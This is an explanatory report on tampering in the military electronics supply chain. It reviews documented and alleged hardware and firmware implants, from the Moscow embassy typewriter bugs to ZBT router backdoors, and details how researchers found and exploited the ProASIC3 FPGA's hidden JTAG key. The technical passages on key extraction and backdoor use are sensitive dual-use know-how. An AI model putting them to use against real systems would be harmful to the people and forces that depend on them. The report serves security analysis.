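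Emulation means designing a modern chip that fits the same socket and behaves like the old one. The Defense Logistics Agency has paid for this work since the late 1980s. Its contractor, SRI International, reverse-engineers the original chip and makes replacements in small batches in Princeton, New Jersey. The first replacements went mostly to the F-15 fighter, and the program still supplies chips for that aircraft's flight control computer. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military looks to SRI International for emulation of microelectronics* (2024) reports that SRI's latest production contract is worth $125.6 million over five years. Some chips can't yet be emulated, and the agency is still developing ways to emulate more complex ones.

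The two cost figures for emulation differ so much because they cover different work. The agency had historically spent $73,000 to emulate a part through its existing program. The $1.9 million figure applies to any item that engineers must redevelop without the original technical data, including when they design something different.

Emulated chips pass through few hands. The Defense Logistics Agency owns the production equipment, according to the caption of its *SRI International wafer fabrication foundry*, and a 2024 agency briefing describes the factory as a "trusted foundry." But unlike a forger in Shenzhen, a corrupt employee there would understand the circuit in detail and have a good idea of where the chip is going. The agency's own publicity mentions the F-15's flight control computer as one destination.

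Redesigning the board removes the old chip. It takes about a year and usually costs over $1 million, partly because engineers have to test the new board and qualify it for its operating conditions. It also replaces one known part with several new ones, each with its own suppliers.

Depots can also salvage chips from retired equipment. These chips are physically much like the ones forgers start with, but the depot knows they are used and, if they came from the military's own equipment, where they have been.

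That leaves the independent distributor, who can often ship old stock immediately and without any engineering work. Senator Levin told the Senate Armed Services Committee that buyers of spares for a 10- or 20-year-old system may have "little choice but to go to the open market". Cost is one reason. In the Defense Standardization Program Office's results, repair or salvage cost $65,015 on average, and the next most expensive option, developing a new item or source, cost $655,411. A depot with one broken board will rarely get permission for a project of that size when a broker has the chip in stock.

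Ordinary purchasing rules also bring in new sellers. The Defense Science Board found that the Pentagon puts spare parts out to competition, which routinely replaces the original suppliers. The Pentagon manages stock by part number and often can't tell which weapons use a part, so a purchasing clerk may not know that a cheap memory chip belongs in a missile. The Army had mapped more than 250,000 parts to their weapons, but the department as a whole had no such system. If someone discovered a tampered chip, officials would have struggled to find the other weapons that contained it.

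Nearly every solution to a shortage changes a part or its source, and each change could let in a tampered part. For a second briefing, *Hardware Assurance Interactions with DMSMS and Parts Management*, Mandelbaum and Patterson (2022) asked program offices how they handled this risk. Older programs sometimes had no protection plan, the document that identifies which components need special care. Where a plan existed, some of the people replacing obsolete parts never dealt with it, and no policy covered the parts that depots choose during repairs. These findings are impressions from conversations, not counts, but they match what the Board had found five years earlier.

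### Does age make a weapon easier to subvert?

The Defense Science Board called fielded systems "static targets" because their parts stay the same for years while adversaries study them. It named AEGIS, the Patriot air defense system and the AMRAAM air-to-air missile as weapons that the military had fielded before it required protection plans. Nobody had consistently identified their critical components or vetted the original suppliers to current standards. A flaw that an attacker finds in such a system is likely to remain for a long time, and the depot is likely to need spares, which gives an attacker a chance to sell it a tampered one.

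But age also gives the original chips some protection. Anyone who wanted a Trojan in an AEGIS computer built in 1983 would have had to insert it then. Cold War rivals had a motive but fewer opportunities, because chip companies did more of their own design and manufacturing. Replacement chips don't have this protection. One bought today with a 1986 date code may be much younger, since forgers print whatever date the buyer wants.

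Old circuits are also easier to inspect. Emulation began in 1988 with features of 1.5 microns, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reverse engineering*, and an ordinary optical microscope can show features of that size. Even on a 90-nanometer process, now long outdated, features are about 17 times smaller in each direction, so roughly 280 times as many fit in the same area. An old chip therefore has far less room for a hidden circuit, and an engineer has a realistic chance of tracing every connection.

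The military may not be able to use this advantage. The Defense Science Board reported that the Pentagon had no access to the "gold standard" parts it would need for comparison. Without a clean chip or the original drawings, an inspector can see every gate on a suspect chip but must work out which ones belong there. Inspecting a chip this closely also usually destroys it, so a depot with only one spare would have nothing left to install.

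Isolation also helps protect old weapons, since a hidden circuit in a 1980s missile computer with no network port would have trouble receiving a command. But some old systems aren't isolated. AEGIS, for example, takes in radar returns and exchanges data with other ships. Isolation also doesn't stop a time-bomb Trojan, which is set off by a timer and needs no outside command.

As a weapon ages, its original chips therefore pose less risk than the ones that replace them. Two identical radars built in the same year could carry very different risks if one still had its original chips and the other had been repaired several times. A saboteur would find tampering with replacement chips most useful for making a part fail, because old chips leave little room for the complicated payload needed to direct a weapon.

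### What modernization changes

A modernized weapon needs fewer parts from scrap dealers, at least at first, because its chips are still in production. The military can buy them from the manufacturer or an authorized dealer and write security requirements into the contract. New weapons can also be designed to detect abnormal behavior, shut off a faulty subsystem and accept quick software fixes. The Defense Science Board recommended all of these measures.

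But the new parts are far more complicated. According to the Board, the firmware that starts a computer became about a million times more complex between 1999 and 2015. Even a standard military battery, the BA 5590, now contains electronics to report its charge. Each added chip or piece of firmware gives a saboteur another place to hide something and inspectors more to check. The data links that let a ship share its radar picture or receive an update could also carry a command to a hidden circuit.

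The Pentagon also has limited knowledge of where its modern chips come from. More than 200,000 suppliers help produce its weapons and other goods, according to GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), and the main federal purchasing database provides little information about where they make their products. The database lists the United States as the origin of nearly all the $1.3 billion in microcircuits bought between 2020 and 2024, Army Technology reported. Yet defense officials told GAO that 88 percent of microelectronics production and 98 percent of assembly, packaging and testing take place overseas, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and China. Those percentages cover all microelectronics, not just military purchases, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on the database.

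GAO also warned that foreign suppliers may build "back doors" into their technology to collect intelligence, as Defense News' *US defense industry vulnerable to China, government watchdog warns* (2025) reported. GAO did not identify a compromised weapon in that warning.

Modernization rarely replaces every part at once. AEGIS has faster computers but still needs thousands of emulated chips, so its crews have to worry about both generations of parts. If the Board's 70 percent figure is even roughly right, manufacturers will also have stopped making many of the new chips before the upgraded weapon enters service.

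## Have hidden implants been found in real equipment?

Yes, but none of the confirmed cases involved a weapon. Soviet spies hid transmitters in American typewriters, the CIA and its West German partner sold rigged cipher machines, and in August 2026 a security company reported remote-control code in routers on sale to the public. There is much less evidence for two widely reported claims, about spy chips on server boards and secret radios in Chinese solar equipment. The table lists these cases from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

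| Case | Where the change was | Main evidence | What it gave an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy typewriters, 1976–84 | Hardware | Sixteen machines that investigators recovered | Copies of typed text |
| ZBT routers, 2026 | Firmware | Code that researchers extracted and ran; the maker disputes its purpose | Full control of the router |
| Crypto AG cipher machines, Cold War to 2018 | The cipher design | Internal CIA and West German histories | Readable messages |
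| NSA interception of shipments, around 2010 | Hardware and firmware | Leaked NSA documents | Access to networks |
| Chinese power inverters, 2025 | Hardware (alleged) | Unnamed sources; US laboratories later found no definitive evidence of malice | Possible remote shutdown |
| Supermicro server boards, 2018 | Hardware (alleged) | Anonymous sources; no published board | Access to networks |

Armed forces used some of this equipment, such as the cipher machines, but none of it aimed or fired weapons. The cases closest to weapons are an undocumented access key in a chip sold for military use (the ProASIC3), the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in 2024, and an alleged off switch in a Syrian radar.

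### Sixteen bugged typewriters

Between about 1976 and 1984, Soviet intelligence bugged 16 IBM Selectric typewriters, 13 in the US embassy in Moscow and three in the consulate in Leningrad. Typewriters were good targets because secretaries used them to write documents before anyone encrypted the text. This account comes from *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), an NSA history based on the agency's records and interviews with the people involved.

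A Selectric prints with a ball that has the characters embossed on its surface. When the typist presses a key, small metal arms move in a particular combination to turn and tilt the ball. The Soviets replaced six of these arms with nonmagnetic copies, each with a strong magnet in its tip. Sensors inside a nearby metal bar detected which magnets had moved, and a circuit reduced each movement to a four-bit code. After eight characters, a transmitter in the bar sent the codes in a short radio burst to a listening post.

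The bug's four-bit code allowed only 16 combinations, so several characters had to share a code. NSA analysts thought the listeners probably used the laws of probability to recover the text. The bug also missed spaces and hyphens because they did not move the typing ball. Engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install a bug in half an hour, most likely while Soviet customs officials were holding the typewriter on its way to the embassy.

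NSA started looking for implants because of a warning from an ally. French intelligence had found a bug in a teleprinter at France's Moscow embassy in January 1983, according to Crypto Museum, a website about cipher equipment. NSA learned of it that August and decided to replace nearly all the plug-in equipment in the American embassy, then examine the old equipment in the United States. Staff X-rayed and took apart each replacement before it left, so that they could check later whether anyone had altered it. In 1984 they moved about ten tons of equipment into the embassy, mostly by hand, because the Soviets had turned off the elevator's power. They could obtain only 50 of the 250 typewriters the embassy needed, so they replaced the ones in the most sensitive areas.

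About 25 people searched the returned equipment, and many of them expected to find a bug in the cipher machines. On July 23, 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits inside a metal bar that looked solid. The next morning his colleagues argued about whether it was a bug, since some typewriters had memory circuits. Six of the 44 typewriters in that shipment had bugs, and inspectors found ten more in Moscow and Leningrad.

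Earlier inspections had failed partly because the Soviets knew how the Americans searched. The Soviets could switch the bugs off by remote control during inspections, and the bugs transmitted in the same frequency band as local television. The inspectors' equipment, some of it from the 1950s, could not catch the bugs' short bursts. In 1978 inspectors found an unexplained antenna in the embassy chimney, and a technician examined the typewriters but X-rayed only the motor and parts of the power supply. Maneki says he missed the bugs because they ran on batteries at the time, but according to her dates, one typewriter with a mains-powered bug was shipped in November 1977.

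The typewriters met all five conditions for latent control, except that the payload could only leak text. But the circumstances were unusually favorable to the Soviets. The typewriters sat in two Soviet cities for years, within radio range of a listening post, and had room inside for batteries and a transmitter. An attacker who wanted to reach a circuit inside an American missile would have none of these advantages.

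### Intercepted shipments and rigged cipher machines

American agencies have also altered equipment in transit, a practice known as interdiction. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden show that US spies favor it, according to Bloomberg's *The Big Hack* (2018). In one of these documents, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in *No Place to Hide* (2014), an NSA manager explained in 2010 that staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed beacons in the devices and sent them on to the customer. One beacon made contact after several months and gave the agency a way into the network.

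In December 2013, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published an NSA catalog of firmware and hardware implants, including a device that attached to the JTAG port of a Dell server. The documents are strong evidence that the NSA did this work, because they are its own internal descriptions, but weaker evidence of how often it succeeded.

Interdiction is more precise than tampering with goods on the open market, because the attacker can see from the shipping label who the customer is. But the label does not show how the customer will use the equipment, and the agency's staff had to wait months for that one beacon to make contact.

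The secret owners of Crypto AG, a Swiss company, controlled the design of its cipher machines, so they didn't need to intercept them. In February 2020 *The Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF (German) and SRF (Swiss) reported that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had jointly bought the company in 1970. The reporters relied on internal histories from both agencies. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The company sold machines to more than 120 countries, many of which used them for military and diplomatic messages.

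The machines encrypted messages with ciphers that NSA had helped design so that its analysts could break them far more easily than a sound cipher. A customer who opened a machine would have found no extra part, because the weakness was in the cipher itself, which the parts carried out correctly. During the 1982 Falklands War, American analysts read Argentine messages this way and passed the intelligence to Britain.

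Peter Frutiger, an engineer at Crypto AG, traveled to Damascus to deal with Syrian complaints and apparently fixed the weaknesses in the machines there. NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic traffic, and the company fired him in 1977. His case shows that a competent engineer could find and repair the flaw, but most customers had no engineer who knew the machines that well. The operation also missed the two governments that mattered most to its owners, the Soviet Union and China, because they never bought from the company.

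Crypto AG's equipment let the company's owners in Washington read valuable messages, such as Argentine orders, but did not let them issue orders themselves.

### Did Chinese spies put chips on Supermicro's boards?

The Bloomberg article that discussed interdiction was mainly about a much larger allegation against China. Supermicro, a California company, supplied motherboards (the main circuit boards of computers) for servers around the world and used contract factories in China. In 2015 Amazon was considering buying Elemental Technologies, an Oregon company whose servers contained these boards. Bloomberg reported that Elemental's technology had handled drone footage for the CIA, and that testers found a tiny chip on the boards that was not part of the original design.

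Robertson and Riley, who wrote the article, cited two officials who said that operatives from a unit of China's army had inserted the chips during manufacture. One official told them that the attack had eventually reached almost 30 companies, including a major bank and government contractors. The article also named Apple as a victim.

The alleged chip could be as small as a grain of rice and resembled an ordinary component. It supposedly connected to the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators repair or restart a server remotely. From there it could change instructions on their way to the main processor, contact an outside computer and fetch more code. This design would make sense for a spy, because a chip that small could hold little code but would need only enough to bring in a larger program.

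Bloomberg said that 17 people, including current and former national security officials and people inside Apple and Amazon, had confirmed the manipulation of the hardware or other elements of the attacks. It granted all 17 anonymity, and the people it named were outside experts. The 17 were counted across several different claims, so they had not necessarily all seen an altered board.

#### The denials and the audit

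Apple said it had never found malicious chips in its servers and was not under a gag order. Amazon said it had found no modified hardware in Elemental's systems. Supermicro said it knew of no investigation and that no government agency had contacted it about one. Apple had stopped buying from Supermicro in 2016, but told Bloomberg this followed an unrelated and relatively minor security incident. The China Project's *Did China successfully hack hardware at the CIA, Apple, Amazon* connects that explanation to an earlier report in which Apple acknowledged finding malware in a download from Supermicro's customer portal.

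Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Department of Homeland Security said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said he had seen no evidence of the attack. In December 2018 Supermicro announced that an outside firm, which Reuters identified as Nardello & Co., had tested samples of its boards, including models it had sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware. Supermicro paid for the audit. Clean samples cannot rule out a few altered boards sent to chosen customers, but they are harder to reconcile with an attack on almost 30 companies.

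#### The 2021 sequel

Bloomberg stood by its report and published a second one, *The Long Hack*, in February 2021. It said that in 2010 the Pentagon had found thousands of its servers sending data about military networks to China because of code hidden in their startup firmware. It also described a 2014 breach at Intel through a Supermicro update, and a long FBI investigation. Bloomberg said it had spoken to more than 50 people, and it named a few of them. A former security chief at the chip company Altera recalled an official briefing about an unauthorized chip on a Supermicro board, but did not claim to have examined the board himself. Supermicro rejected the article, and NSA said it could not confirm the Pentagon incident.

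If true, the Pentagon story would be more relevant to armed forces than the story about the rice-sized chip. But it concerns firmware on office and network servers, and the report did not describe the code in any weapon.

#### How strong is the case?

Bloomberg's supporters can point out that the typewriter story was true despite unnamed sources and muddled technical details. CBS News revealed that operation in March 1985 through unnamed sources, and Maneki confirms that CBS was right about the attack. Later press accounts got the mechanism wrong, and *Discover* magazine suggested that the Soviets had timed the sound of the keys. The method Bloomberg described was also feasible. In late 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small device that altered the management controller's firmware on a Supermicro board. Officials also have reasons to keep a counterintelligence investigation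 secret, even from most people in the companies concerned.

But NSA had the typewriters, and it later displayed the bugged metal bar in a museum. Neither Bloomberg article included a photograph of an altered board. *A Chip Off the Old Computer* (Rash, 2018) called the pictures in the first article "stylized images". In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) found the attack plausible but did not think it was real, because if spies had put chips on boards in large numbers, someone would have published a photograph by then. He added that there were easier and less obvious ways to plant a backdoor in networking equipment. Supermicro's management controller already ran complex firmware, so an attacker who could change that firmware would not need a physical chip that someone might find.

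The denials are also unusually specific. A company that wanted to hide an investigation could have declined to comment, and a public company risks legal trouble if it makes detailed false statements to investors. The story could have gone wrong if people who heard about Apple's malware incident secondhand confused bad firmware with a bad chip, but nobody has shown that this happened.

The chip allegation remains unproven, and the lack of a tampered board counts heavily against it because the report described so many victims. The firmware claims are more believable because such an attack is easier to carry out, but they too rest on what people told Bloomberg, not on code that others can examine.

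### Were there secret radios in Chinese power inverters?

In May 2025 Reuters reported, in a story carried by TechCentral, that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, which convert the current from solar panels into the form that the electricity grid uses. Manufacturers often build in remote access for updates and maintenance, and utilities typically install firewalls to stop the inverters from communicating directly with China. An undocumented device could let an outsider bypass the firewall.

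Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who would not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found. One said experts had also found cellular radios in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. The US Department of Energy told Reuters that manufacturers did not always disclose what their products could do, and that an undisclosed function "may not have malicious intent".

The department's laboratories then inspected about 30 inverters. They found two whose communications did not match the documentation and judged both differences unintentional, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). The department explained that product documents often list only the communication features that are switched on, so a manual may not mention a radio that the buyer never ordered. Its report, dated January 20, 2026, went to some companies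 in the energy industry but not to the public, radio station WKZO reported.

This finding weakens the original claim but does not settle it. It concerns inverters, not batteries, and the laboratories may not have examined the same models as Reuters's sources. The phrase "no definitive evidence" also allows for ambiguous results. The two sides may even be describing the same thing, since a radio missing from the manual is an undocumented communication device whether a spy put it there or a factory used one circuit board for several products.

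Danish investigators were also looking at unexplained components in imported energy equipment, but pv magazine reported that the trade group Green Power Denmark had ruled out a link to the American inverters and said the equipment did not come from the solar sector.

An attacker may not need a hidden radio anyway. The security company Jakkaru found a flaw in small inverters from the Chinese manufacturer AP Systems that would have let an intruder take over about 100,000 of them over the internet and shut them down together. Authentication was weak because the inverters identified themselves with keys based on predictable serial numbers. AP Systems fixed the flaw after Jakkaru reported it, according to pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026). The flaw could have allowed disabling on order, the second of the four grades of effect, without anyone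 planting anything.

Governments have restricted Chinese inverters despite the laboratories' findings. In April 2026, the European Union announced a ban on public funding for projects that use them, according to PV Tech's *US considers ban on Chinese solar inverters*. Huang's *US FCC curbs Chinese inverters and robots* (2026) reported that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) imposed its own restrictions in July. A government can support such policies without believing that the inverters contain secret radios because, as PV Tech points out, manufacturers can already control their products remotely, and the largest ones supply the inverters for enough of Europe's solar power to disrupt the grid.

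### What did researchers find in ZBT routers?

The evidence for the router findings is much firmer. Shenzhen Zhibotong Electronics (ZBT) makes routers that it sells under its own brands and through other companies. In *ENDLESSDOORS Is Phoning Home. Pick Up*, published in August 2026 by the security company VulnCheck, Baines described a program in the routers' firmware that starts with the router and repeatedly tries to contact an outside server. The router carries out any command the server sends back, with full administrator rights, and the program does not check the server's identity. Baines set up a substitute server on an isolated network and used it to take control of a router he had bought.

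Baines found the program in 21 firmware files for 20 models, including every file on ZBT's download page. Because the router makes the first connection, a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic does not stop it. Baines calls the program an implant, but ZBT shipped it as part of the firmware, so it is a backdoor as this report uses the term.

ZBT said the feature was for after-sales maintenance and generally remained only on sample units. The files on its public download page make that hard to accept. TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors* reported that the company then withdrew the affected firmware and promised corrected versions. NVD's *CVE-2026-66747 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, also lists the program as an "implant", but this is not independent confirmation because VulnCheck assigned the entry's number itself.

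VulnCheck then bought an $88 router from a small New York company that had put its own name on ZBT hardware. The router's 2019 firmware contained two more hidden programs, which Baines named DARKLANTERN and SPEAKINGSTONE in *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain*. DARKLANTERN accepts commands from anyone on the internet who knows the format. A scan between August 18 and 21 found 203 exposed devices in 22 countries.

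Like the program in the newer routers, SPEAKINGSTONE contacts a server, but it can also steal the owner's internet login details and redirect traffic to other sites. Nobody had registered the backup web address in its code, so VulnCheck registered it. By August 21, 392 devices had contacted it, 390 of them in China. Most were the same model, which China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, appeared to have supplied to its customers.

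Baines concluded that SPEAKINGSTONE was a domestic Chinese surveillance tool that had also ended up in routers for export. His count supports this only in part. The 392 devices may not be typical, because a router tries the backup address only if nobody has given it a main one. VulnCheck also could not see the routers that were contacting ZBT's own server. A phone company might want remote access to its customers' routers for maintenance, but that does not explain why the programmers broke the backup address into fragments, which hid it from a simple text search, or why one of the other programs has a name that makes it look like part of the operating system.

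The poor security suggests carelessness, because a spy agency would normally want to be the only one able to use its backdoor, and ZBT's left the routers open to strangers. But a spy agency's programmers can also be careless, so the poor security doesn't rule out spying. The motive matters less to a router's owner, because either way anyone who could impersonate the server could take over the router.

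The routers reach the highest of the four grades, directing the system, because an outsider can send them new instructions at any time and does not have to choose the effect in advance. None of the hardware cases here clearly reached that grade. The routers allow this because they have a computer that will run any program and a permanent internet connection. An older missile's steering chip may have neither.

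Buyers may have trouble avoiding ZBT's hardware because it is sold under many names. The FCC has banned new foreign-made routers, but the ban does not cover these older models, according to Schenck (2026) in *Maybe the FCC was onto something*. Not all ZBT-based routers contain the backdoors. Baines found no hidden programs in firmware from MOFI, a Canadian company that sold routers based on ZBT's hardware but developed its own software for them. Replacing the firmware can remove such a backdoor, whereas removing the implants in the Moscow typewriters meant finding and taking out a metal bar.

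## Was there a backdoor in the ProASIC3 chip?

The ProASIC3, a chip used in military and industrial equipment, did have a backdoor, although its maker probably built it for factory testing. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, described a secret key that unlocked hidden functions in the chip. One of these let them copy out the owner's design, which the maker had said was impossible. The evidence points to the American company that designed the chip as the source of the backdoor, although early headlines blamed China.

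### A chip sold on its security

The ProASIC3 is an FPGA, a chip whose circuit is configured by the customer. Actel, a California company, designed it in 2002 and launched it in 2005, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*. Microsemi later took over Actel, and the chips now belong to Microchip. Many FPGAs load their configuration from a separate memory chip at power-on, and a thief can intercept the file as it loads. The ProASIC3 stores its configuration internally, and Actel promised that the files "cannot be read back via JTAG or any other method".

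*High Reliability FPGAs in Fuze and Fuze Safety Applications* (O'Neill, 2016), a presentation to fuze designers by a Microsemi marketing director, lists the F-35 fighter, the A400M military transport and the Boeing 787 among the users of the company's flash-based FPGAs. The list covers several chip families, so it does not prove that the F-35 contains a ProASIC3. Skorobogatov and Woods said the chip was in weapons, guidance and flight control systems, but they had found these uses through Google searches.

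"Military grade" mainly describes how tough the chip is. The Register's *Silicon backdoor* explained that the military version can withstand temperatures from -55 to 125 degrees Celsius. Skorobogatov and Woods tested the A3P250, which went on sale rated for -40 to 85 degrees, according to Design & Reuse's *Actel ProASIC3 Commercial Qualification Completed*. But Microsemi's guide to the military version also advertised encryption and secure updates over the internet, so a weapons designer had reason to expect security as well as toughness.

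The chip had three main protections. An encryption key let it accept encrypted updates, a customer passcode blocked anyone else from rewriting or verifying the configuration, and a permanent lock stopped all further changes. Even with all three off, the customer was supposed to be able to erase, write or verify a configuration but never read it. To verify one, the customer sent the chip a copy, and the chip reported whether it matched.

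### How the researchers found the key

Skorobogatov and Woods began with the JTAG port, through which customers program the chip. A JTAG command is a number, often followed by data. Actel did not publish the chip's commands, but its free design software produced programming scripts with readable names in them. By studying these scripts, the researchers learned which numbers corresponded to the ordinary operations.

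They then built a test board and tried the other command numbers. Each command connects the port to a storage register inside the chip, and an unused command normally connects to a register one bit long. Many undocumented commands connected to longer registers, so they evidently did something. Some of these registers held values that the researchers could not change. These values differed from chip to chip and came from a block of memory that the factory had filled and locked.

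To learn what the commands did, the researchers measured the chip's power draw through a small resistor in its supply line. A chip's power draw varies slightly with its operations and data, which makes it a side channel. One hidden function required a 128-bit key, which Actel had protected against power measurements as carefully as it had protected the customer's passcode.

In an ordinary power attack, the attacker guesses part of a key and looks for a change in the power trace when the guess is right. On the ProASIC3, noise hid this change. With a standard oscilloscope, the researchers could not recover a single bit of the passcode in two weeks. They calculated that they would see a difference only after guessing 32 consecutive bits correctly. Trying all of the roughly 4.3 billion combinations at 15 seconds each would take about 2,000 years.

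Skorobogatov and Woods got around this with pipeline emission analysis, a technique they had patented. Custom hardware filters the signal, delays it by one clock period and compares the chip's responses to different inputs as they arrive, instead of recording the whole signal and processing it later. The hardware needs a bandwidth of only 20 kilohertz, compared with 200 megahertz for the oscilloscope. Electronic noise rises with the square root of bandwidth, so reducing the bandwidth by a factor of 10,000 reduces this noise by a factor of 100. The components cost less than $100, and extracting the key took 32 hours, according to the slides presented with the paper.

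The key let the researchers change the locked factory memory, but to read the customer's design they still had to work out which control register settings turned on reading, and then unscramble the data. The scrambling was weak, because changing one bit of input changed only one bit of output. After undoing it, they could read the configuration.

### What they called a backdoor

Skorobogatov and Woods used the word "backdoor" only for the function that read the protected configuration. They accepted that chipmakers often leave undocumented commands in a chip for testing and fault-finding. The ProASIC3's other hidden functions controlled internal memories and registers but did not in themselves give access to protected data.

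An attacker could still use the hidden registers. The researchers used them to adjust a voltage and recovered a configuration from a chip after erasing it, because faint traces of the old data remained in the memory cells. A weapon that erased its ProASIC3 when captured might therefore not have protected its secrets.

The researchers could also steal a design without the backdoor. They could extract the encryption key in a fraction of a second and then use the verify command to guess the configuration a few bits at a time. This took a week and 50 chips, so it would be more practical for a thief with many copies of a product than for an army with one captured missile.

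### Who put it there?

An early draft of the paper became public on May 28, 2012, and news sites reported that Chinese manufacturers had planted a backdoor in an American military chip. The same day, the security researcher Robert Graham argued in Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012) that the function was probably a debugging feature. He wrote that JTAG is one of the most common ready-made blocks in chip design. Changing the chip to remove it before sale would be expensive, so a maker might instead protect the dangerous commands with a key. Graham thought it was "open to interpretation" whether to call that a security feature or a secret backdoor.

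Microsemi responded on May 31 that it disabled the internal test facility in every chip it shipped, and that nobody could enter the facility in a customer-programmed chip without the customer's passcode. It said the strongest security setting blocked access even with the passcode. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Chip Maker Comments on Backdoor Found on Chip* quoted the company as saying it could neither confirm nor deny the findings because the researchers had not given it the technical details or access to their equipment.

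The researchers replied that the same key worked in every ProASIC3, Igloo, Fusion and SmartFusion chip. They said the passcode protected the test functions only if the customer also programmed a special fuse, and that Microsemi did not tell customers about the fuse. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* reproduced both statements. If the researchers were right about the fuse, Microsemi could have described the protection accurately while many of its customers were not using it. The researchers added that an attacker could extract the passcode with the same technique and defeat the permanent lock by inducing faults in the chip.

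In Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012), Graham similarly suggested that the chip had several levels of security and that customers might be shipping products at a lower level than they realized. But he called Microsemi's response dishonest because it ignored the main finding, which was that the researchers had read a configuration the company had said nobody could read.

Skorobogatov and Woods rejected the idea that the feature was an accident. They had found traces of it in Actel's own design software files, and it was part of the chip's security scheme. That is good evidence that Actel built it deliberately, but it could still have been a test feature. Skorobogatov later wrote on his university web page, *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, that Microsemi had reviewed the findings with him and confirmed that this was the factory test interface. Graham therefore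 seems to have been right about its purpose, and the researchers were right that customers had been misled.

#### The China story

Skorobogatov denied starting the China story: "We never said that Chinese have put a backdoor inside Actel's chips". The paper supports his denial, since it attributes the backdoor to the manufacturer, meaning Actel. But the year before, he and Woods had sent government officials a letter, available on the same web page, that opened with British fears of Chinese cyberattacks and described the chip as "manufactured in China". A reader could easily have concluded that a Chinese factory had added the backdoor, although the letter did not say so.

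The chip was probably not made in mainland China either. Design & Reuse's *UMC Low-power Process Helps Actel Put Freeze on IGLOO Competition* (2006), a joint announcement by Actel and the Taiwanese foundry UMC, named UMC as the main manufacturer of Igloo. Igloo is a close relative of the ProASIC3 and has features of the same size. A reader of Schneier's blog traced the ProASIC3 itself to UMC, which then had factories in Taiwan, Singapore and Japan. The factory matters little, because a foundry worker who tampered with the silicon would not also have left traces in Actel's design software.

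The letter also asked for more funding, and Woods worked for Quo Vadis Labs, the London company that owned the patent on pipeline emission analysis and sold licenses to use it. These financial interests are a reason to distrust the researchers' broadest claims, such as the letter's warning about an attack on "potentially millions of systems". They are a weaker reason to doubt the laboratory results, which the researchers presented at an academic conference and which Microsemi later partly confirmed, according to Skorobogatov.

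### What could an attacker do with it?

An attacker would need the key and access to the chip's JTAG port. To do anything subtle, they would also need to understand the customer's design.

| Goal | What the attacker needs | What the researchers demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the design | One chip, the key and, on some chips, the customer's passcode | They did it in the laboratory |
| Disable the chip | The same keys and access to the port | They said it was possible but reported no test |
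| Change what the chip does | The same access, plus knowledge of the design and the circuit board | They rewrote protected memory but reported no altered product |
| Attack many systems remotely | All of the above, and a networked processor wired to the port in each system | Nothing |

The key is the easiest part to get, because an attacker can extract it from a chip bought in a shop and use it on the others. If the customer has programmed the special fuse, the attacker also needs that customer's passcode and would have to extract it from one of the customer's own chips.

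The main military risk is therefore theft of information from captured equipment. Graham thought the armed forces cared little about copying, but readers of his blog objected that a crashed drone might contain secret methods for recognizing targets or resisting jamming. Such theft is a leak under the four grades of effect, and the attacker doesn't need access to a weapon still in service.

Directing a weapon is much harder than disabling it. Suppose the steering chip in a guided missile were a ProASIC3. Someone with a captured missile could copy the configuration, but the copy would be a long string of bits in a format that Actel kept secret. They would have to decode the format, reconstruct the circuit and work out which pins carried steering commands. They could then write an altered version, but would still have to load it into other missiles through their JTAG ports. To disable a missile,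 they could skip most of this work and erase or burn out the chip, which would leave the missile unable to steer.

#### Could the attack be remote?

Skorobogatov and Woods warned that a computer worm could carry the key, search for JTAG ports and reprogram chips over the internet. They pointed out that Microsemi advertised remote updates. In the system Microsemi described, however, a separate processor on the same board receives the update and passes it to the FPGA, which is not directly on the internet. An attacker would have to take over that processor first, and it would have to be connected to the JTAG port.

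Engineers who commented on Schneier's blog disagreed about how common such a connection is. One FPGA designer said the port usually goes to its own connector, with nothing attached once the product is in use. Another said he always wired it to the processor so that he could update products without opening the case. Skorobogatov moved closer to the first view in *Security, Reliability and Backdoors* (2014), where he said that test ports are usually separate from a device's remote access and not connected to the network.

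The remote attack is plausible against boards wired for updates, but the paper did not demonstrate it, and it would not work on every device containing the chip. A missile in a storage container is an unlikely target. The computer a depot uses to program the missile's chips is a better target, because it plugs into the programming port and may have been on a network. An attacker who compromised that computer would need no contact with the missile, but would have to wait for a technician to connect the computer to it.

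### Why the maker's intent hardly matters

Chipmakers need test functions to check each chip before sale and to find out why a returned chip failed. This may require reading memory that the customer is not allowed to see. But an enemy who has the key can use the same functions as an Actel engineer examining a faulty chip.

Skorobogatov found the same problem in other devices. An HP laboratory multimeter accepted undocumented commands that let a connected computer rewrite the meter's memory and run new code on it, which could make it give false readings. He could also force a smartcard chip into its factory test mode with a laser pulse. He did not claim that either maker had meant harm.

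As with the Rowhammer memory flaw, a human researcher or an AI that finds such a function doesn't have to plant anything, because the manufacturer has already shipped it to every customer.

Actel made this worse by using one key for whole families of chips. With a separate key for each chip, an attacker who broke one would have had to start again on the next. Actel could probably have done this, since the factory was already loading unique values into every ProASIC3.

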